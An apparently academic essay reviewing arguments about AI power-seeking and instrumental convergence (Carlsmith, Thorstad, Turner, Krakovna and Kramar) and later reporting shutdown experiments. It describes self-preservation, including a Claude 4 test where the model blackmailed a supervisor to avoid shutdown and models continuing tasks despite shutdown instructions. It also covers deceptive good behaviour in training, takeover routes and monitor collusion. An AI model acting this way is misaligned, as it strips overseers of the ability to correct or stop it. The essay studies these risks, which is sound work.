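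Defenders can therefore return to Omohundro's chess robot. Shutdown sets back a goal like the robot's, however goals in general are distributed. We need a distribution when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but we usually know something about the goals of an AI system that people have built to run a company or carry out a long research project. Switching off such a system would set back many of these goals.

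This is a good reply to Gallow's result about survival, but it only re-establishes the usefulness claim. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Shutdown would set back that goal, but so would stopping to build better technology or hoard resources, because either would delay the milk. To predict what Sia will do, we still have to compare its options.

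Critics disagree about whether a rational agent will preserve its goals. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. Gallow's Sia judges a change to its goals beforehand, by its present desires. Carlsmith's planners presumably do the same, so they could still resist such changes even if Southan and colleagues are right.

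Another objection comes from Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), which argues that if promoting a goal means making it more probable, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. On this view, the claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until we know what else the agent could do.

### Carlsmith's revised conditions

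Carlsmith now puts that comparison at the centre of his account. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. We have to look at all of a system's motivations and all its options, not just at whether some part of its motivation gives it some incentive to seek power. He had set out most of this account the year before, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024). The account has three kinds of conditions.

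The conditions on agency are stricter than the agentic planning condition in Carlsmith's 2021 report. The system must be able to plan, and a plan must be driving its behaviour in the case at hand. It must be coherent enough to carry the plan out, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. The plans it considers must also include one for seeking power.

A system might not consider a power-seeking plan because the plan is far too bad by the system's own standards, just as you wouldn't think of conquering the world to get someone the coffee they asked for. Or it might overlook a plan it would have chosen, like a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing an elderly neighbour but never thinks of it. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on the second kind of failure, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make a mistake. In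 the discussion under the 2024 essay, Tom Davidson suggested that developers could deliberately cause such failures by consistently giving low reward in training to systems that consider undesirable power-seeking plans.

The argument's conditions on motivation require a system to care at least somewhat about bringing about outcomes in the world, and to care about them over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers, however useful they would be. Carlsmith thinks the time requirement is a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI system will care about the whole future. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that do. But people may want a system to help a company grow over five years, and a system trained to be harmless might come to care about harm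 in the distant future without anyone intending it.

Carlsmith expects capable AI agents to meet these conditions, or something close to them, by default, because companies are trying to build systems that carry out long and complicated tasks. He is much less sure about the incentives, which he breaks down into five factors:

- Satisfaction: how much the system values its best benign option, the best plan that does not involve seeking power in problematic ways.
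- Ambition: how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded, in the circumstances in which it would have to use it.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or stealing.
- Chance of success, by its own estimate.
- Aversion to failure: how bad it finds the outcomes in which it tries to gain power and fails.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run, how much she minds stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

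### A worked illustration

Carlsmith assumes that a system gives more weight to likelier outcomes, but not that it strictly maximises expected value. If we do assume that, we can put his factors into a formula. Let *B* be the value of the best benign option, *S* the value of success, *I* the cost of inhibition, *F* the value of failure and *p* the chance of success. Seeking power is then rational when

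$$p\,(S-I)+(1-p)\,F > B$$

Suppose the benign option is worth 0.90 to the system, a successful attempt to gain power is worth 0.95 (1.00 minus 0.05 for inhibition), and a failed attempt is worth 0. Seeking power is rational only if the chance of success is above 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. If the benign option is worth 0.20, a chance above about 21% is enough. The numbers here and in the variations below are invented.

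| Benign option | Inhibition | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | above 95% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | −1 | above 97% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 | no chance is high enough |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | above 21% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | −1 | above 62% |

If we ignore inhibition, success is worth more to the system than the benign option in all five cases, so the usefulness claim holds. Whether the system seeks power depends on the other numbers. Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire because he has a decent alternative and a poor chance of success. Thorstad's inhibition would stop him from robbing a bank even if he were certain to succeed.

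The value of the benign option makes the largest difference, and people disagree about it. RobertM, a commenter on the 2024 essay, expected it to be close to zero for a misaligned system because he thought the system's values would have almost nothing in common with ours. He also doubted that the system would face a clear choice between the benign option and seeking power, since it might prefer plans that look benign while gradually shifting the balance of power in its favour.

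Carlsmith concludes from the framework that developers can try to change a system's motivations, its options, or both, and that neither attempt has to succeed completely. Societies similarly prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, without needing citizens who could be trusted with unlimited power.

### Why the classic argument needs easy takeover

Much of the older literature, including Bostrom's book and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, concerns a superintelligent system with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which the system could take over very easily and in many different ways. Most of the difficulties then disappear, because the system will almost certainly succeed and can ignore the consequences of failure. It can also probably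 find a route that avoids its inhibitions, such as causing deaths in a way that does not meet its internal definition of killing. In the formula, *p* is close to 1 and *I* is close to 0, so seeking power is rational whenever success is worth even slightly more than the benign option. Tarsney's results are also most predictive when an agent can come close to absolute power.

Carlsmith illustrates how much the argument depends on this assumption with Bostrom's example of an AI system that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. Suppose the system cares about nothing else and is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists. Taking over the world can raise that probability by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a 1% risk of being shut down and losing the paperclip would make the attempt irrational.

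An AI system might not try to take over even if it could do so easily. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith points out that the available way of taking over may make the result less attractive, as when the only way to win a flourishing kingdom is to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. A system may also have other motives that favour the benign option, like a person who would rather spend the month with their family than on a campaign of conquest. One can reply by supposing that the system could take the kingdom intact without leaving home, but that assumes it has even more power. And if developers can select a system's motives, it matters less what most possible motives would favour. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with the comparison that most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car to fail. Carlsmith regards it as an open empirical question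 whether developers can select motives well enough.

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that takeover could be easy and still not be worth it. He argued that an AI system that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and lawfully buy a huge number of them. He added that war is wasteful and that other AI systems would have reasons to resist an attempt at conquest. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Carlsmith's assumption of easy takeover already accounts for the resources lost in fighting and the risk of defeat, and that takeover need not involve war. AI systems might spread an ideology that led people to submit to them, or lobby for laws that let them build factories whose waste heat would boil the oceans.

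Barnett is right that seizing power could be easy without being rational, since the benign option might be nearly as good as success. But his argument is strongest where other agents can fight back or have something to trade. A system with a decisive strategic advantage could take what it would otherwise have to buy, so it would prefer trade only if it wanted little more than trade could provide, or objected to taking things by force.

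### Many AI systems at once

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities increased extremely fast, but he does not think this is obvious. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already be in use, some of them to improve security and monitor the new system, and rival projects would have powerful systems of their own.

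Carlsmith is less hopeful about avoiding a broader vulnerability, in which people stay in power only because AI systems choose not to seek it or because active efforts to restrict their options succeed. Those efforts may depend on powerful AI systems. A system assigned to monitor another might approve behaviour that it recognises as dangerous. Or one company's system might escape control, and a second company's system, brought in to help stop it, might also escape without any agreement between the two.

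Much of the classic argument would also apply if many systems could easily take over together, or if each could easily escape control, but it would need extra premises. Several systems would have to be misaligned instead of one, which is more likely if they are copies of one model or their developers used similar training methods. If the systems cooperate, they must be able to coordinate, and each must prefer a share of what they gain to the alternatives, including a deal with people. Even copies might not cooperate if each wanted power for itself. If the systems act separately, they must act close enough together in time that people cannot deal with the first before the next starts.

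In the 2024 discussion, one commenter complained that the 2021 report had ignored the costs and benefits of seeking power, although Gallow, Thorstad and Barnett had all raised the issue. The commenter withdrew the complaint after Carlsmith pointed to passages that did discuss it, but Carlsmith agreed that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the report's weakest parts. He still thinks his original thesis is reasonable as a claim about what a system would do on some possible input. For the inputs a system will actually receive, he no longer sees a "very clean argument" unless the system could take over very easily. For weaker systems, he sees a collection of difficulties in controlling their objectives, capabilities and circumstances, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

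## Whether trained AI systems behave as the argument predicts

In Carlsmith's revised account, a great deal depends on a system's objectives, and those depend largely on its training. Developers mostly train a neural network by reinforcing the behaviour they prefer, rather than writing its objectives by hand, and they can penalise power-seeking. Carlsmith therefore allows for an exception to his thesis, in which training produces planners that have flawed objectives but never consider plans for gaining power.

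### Training a planner not to seek power

Carlsmith expects training to select strongly against any power-seeking trainers can see, and perhaps against thinking about it too. If this turned out to be easy, he says, it would be great news for safety, even if the systems still misbehaved in other ways.

Carlsmith doubts that it will be easy to train a system to plan while ignoring what it knows about power exactly when that knowledge would be useful. But this is an impression, not a result, and he accepts that such planning may prove easy to select for.

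The habit would also have to persist outside training. Carlsmith points out that a system in use will meet situations that its trainers never tested, partly because its own actions change the world. Having real influence is itself a difference from training, and a sophisticated system might notice it. But training may not have to be very precise. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he suggests that if a system could take over only by a few specific means, such as hacking or lying, penalising obvious examples of these might be enough.

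Ngo and colleagues describe a worse possibility in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They argue that a system with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. It would therefore earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. Once it detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If they are right, good behaviour under supervision is poor evidence of good motives. But they start from a system that already has misaligned goals and understands its situation, so they need a separate account of how training produces such goals.

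### How flawed objectives could survive training

Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect misaligned behaviour. One is that developers usually train on a proxy, something that tends to accompany the behaviour they want but can occur without it. In one of his examples, people rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people gave feedback on a grasping task, and the system learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

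Such faults are generally easy to fix in weak systems, but Carlsmith worries about systems whose behaviour people can't fully understand. People's ratings reliably show what they want only if they understand what they are rating, and a capable system might earn high ratings by hiding information. People want advanced AI partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, which also makes it hard to foresee how a system will satisfy a proxy without serving the proxy's purpose.

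The other reason would apply even if developers could measure exactly what they wanted. Much of machine learning involves searching for systems that perform well by some measure, without controlling which goals they learn. Suppose developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. Nobody would notice the difference until the system entered a maze where the arrow was not at the exit.

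Carlsmith compares AI training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. Thorstad cites a machine learning agent that was trained to open chests with keys and also learned to value the keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Carlsmith thinks how often this will happen is an open empirical question. Proxies may be simpler to learn than the real target and may give faster feedback. Many goals could lead a strategically aware system to behave well in training, because good performance may bring it more influence later, whereas few goals involve caring about good behaviour for its own sake. But he recognises that the systems that do care about it might perform best. Developers could also search for inputs that expose bad objectives, or learn to read a system's objectives from its internal workings.

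The examples support the first part of Carlsmith's thesis, that a trained system may pursue an objective nobody intended, but none of them involves a system trying to gain power over people. Whether such a system would seek power depends on its objective.

### Counting possible goals

Turner's theorems suggest one way to approach that question: consider many possible goals and count how many favour power. Garfinkel warns against this with a comparison to car parts, because neither engineers nor training processes choose at random.

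Thorstad makes the objection precise with an agent that can shut down, enter the room on its left, or enter the one on its right. The agent assigns a value to each of eight states: being shut down, standing at the start, and three states in each room. Swapping two of the values can change what the agent does.

| | Shutdown | Start | Left room | Right room | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
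| The agent's own values | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Go right |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Go left |

If we shuffled the eight values at random, the 3 would land on shutdown only one time in eight. The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the values in one of the other rows. Thorstad doubts that this is true of an agent that can learn values and has had reasonable, though imperfect, training. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is possible, but he could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her greatly increases the number of bad permutations, but it hardly changes the chance that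 he will harm her.

The example works because we already know that Thorstad's upbringing gave him decent values. Whether training has done the same for an AI system is the point in dispute. His objection shows that counting permutations can't settle this, but it doesn't show that training will give AI systems decent values.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. His theorem assumes that the agent tries to maximise its reward function, but in real training reward strengthens some kinds of behaviour over others, and the resulting system need not try to maximise reward.

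Turner originally presented the work as basic theory, a starting point for formal reasoning before moving to realistic tasks. He also argued that the lesson would carry over to agents that fall short of optimal, because if people can see that most goals are better served by staying on, a superintelligent agent should be able to see it too. He later said he had been wrong to defend the study of optimal policies, although he still thought we might learn something from the theorems about goals that an agent represents internally and uses in planning.

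### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply the theorems to goals of roughly that kind. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, which may differ from the reward function its trainers used. They then consider every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the rewards it received. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

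The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or do something else. Any goal that fits the training record and makes shutting down the best choice can be turned into a new goal by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The new goal fits the training record equally well, because neither state came up in training. Under the new goal, the agent would collect the reward for shutting down only once but could collect the other reward repeatedly, so if it is patient enough, it does better by staying on.

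If the agent can return to *n* states in this way, then for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least *n* favour avoiding it. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals will lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, this is 90%.

This is a real advance on Turner's original result, because it discards every goal that training would have exposed. It also makes clear how much training leaves open. But Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, and two of them carry most of the weight. One is that the agent's goal is a random draw from the compatible goals. The other is that nothing the agent can reach from the new situation came up in training. (The remaining four are that the agent learns a goal at all, that the states and actions are finite in number, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cares enough about later rewards.)

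The CoinRun result is a reason to doubt the random draw. When the coin moved, the agent carried on towards the end of the level, a feature it had met in every training game, rather than starting to value arbitrary things. If learned goals generally concern familiar features, most of the compatible goals in the count are ones that no real agent would acquire. Developers can also train a system on requests to shut down, and the theorem doesn't cover a system for which shutdown is familiar. The theorem also doesn't answer Garfinkel's question of which compatible goals training tends to select.

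### Understanding a value and holding it

Thorstad thinks that training language models tends to select fairly sensible goals. Many classic warnings involve a machine that takes an instruction too literally. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumours to every living person to test its treatments faster.

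Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it answered that it would not, because the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. It also rejected collecting keys and leaving the chests shut. Thorstad infers that systems trained on text about nearly all of human life are much less likely to go wrong in the way the simple game-playing agents did. He accepts that their goals may still be somewhat misaligned, but says that no known example comes close to the degree that the catastrophic pursuit claim requires.

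This is a strong answer to the fear that a capable machine would misunderstand us, but it shows much less about what goals the machine would have. Carlsmith had already argued that advanced systems will probably understand what people want, because they couldn't be useful otherwise, and that the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. He imagines training sophisticated agents to get bananas in a setting where they have to understand people. The agents might learn exactly what we mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever we rewarded them with bananas, while bananas remained their main goal.

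Thorstad's evidence is also limited to what GPT-4o said it would do. A model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task to finish and the means to interfere with people, so tests of what models do are more informative.

### Blackmail to prevent a shutdown

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses two such tests. In one, which drew attention in 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could work out from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

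This behavior fits Carlsmith's pattern better than hide-and-seek did. The model combined two facts and used one of them to keep itself running, in a setting described in ordinary language rather than a game it had played repeatedly. A natural explanation is that the model was reasoning from a goal that shutdown would have prevented it from achieving.

The model may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The experimenters had put the threat of shutdown and a secret the model could use to prevent it in the same small set of emails, and language models learn from many stories in which people use such secrets. A model acting out a story would still be a concern, since with a real email account it could send a real threat. But it might not look for ways to avoid shutdown when none had been provided, whereas a model protecting a goal should.

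### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In the other test, which produced more data, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, the researchers told the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

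The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had instructions to complete a task and no reason to think that the shutdown was more than an interruption.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they told it to allow the shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

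Conflicting instructions explain most of these results quite well. GPT-5 and o3 almost always allowed shutdown when told to, and Grok 4 did so once it was told which instruction took priority. A learned habit may also have played a part. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, which could have taught Grok 4 to push past obstacles without reasoning about what it would lose by being shut down. A goal-based explanation, in which the models had the goal of solving the remaining problems and recognized that shutdown would prevent this, would have to explain why adding one sentence to the instructions removed nearly all of the resistance.

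Further tests by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, strengthen the case that ambiguity explains the resistance to shutdown. When they told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to keep requesting the next task, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out.

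The second result is strong evidence against these models having survival as a goal in itself, since the news should have made such a model resist harder. It is weaker evidence against their having a goal of getting the maths done, because a model with that goal might let a better mathematician take over.

Thorstad accepts that Palisade's work provides some evidence that leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones will too unless developers act to prevent it. He denies that it provides much evidence about whether they would resist when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. The test involved no serious harm, it was one study of one task, and the resistance was largely limited to Grok 4, which already had a reputation as unusually risky. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

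The last point is too generous to the models. Before anyone told them to comply, the three that resisted most were also the three most capable, and the argument from instrumental convergence is about capable systems. This may be a coincidence, since it involves only three models and one task, but it isn't reassuring. Thorstad's point about the stakes is stronger. A model that keeps working through a set of maths problems gives up very little by doing so, and we can't infer from its behaviour how it would weigh its task against serious harm to people.

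Carlsmith's 2021 thesis covers behavior that falls short of catastrophe. If Grok 4 kept itself running against a clear instruction because it was planning to achieve some objective of its own, that would be a small example of the misaligned power-seeking he had in mind. The tests don't establish whether it resisted for that reason, since most of the variations changed the wording of the instructions. A more informative experiment would keep the instructions clear and fixed, and change only how much the shutdown would set back the model's task. If the model were planning toward a goal, it should resist more when shutdown would set the task back further, and hardly at all when another system was ready to finish the work.
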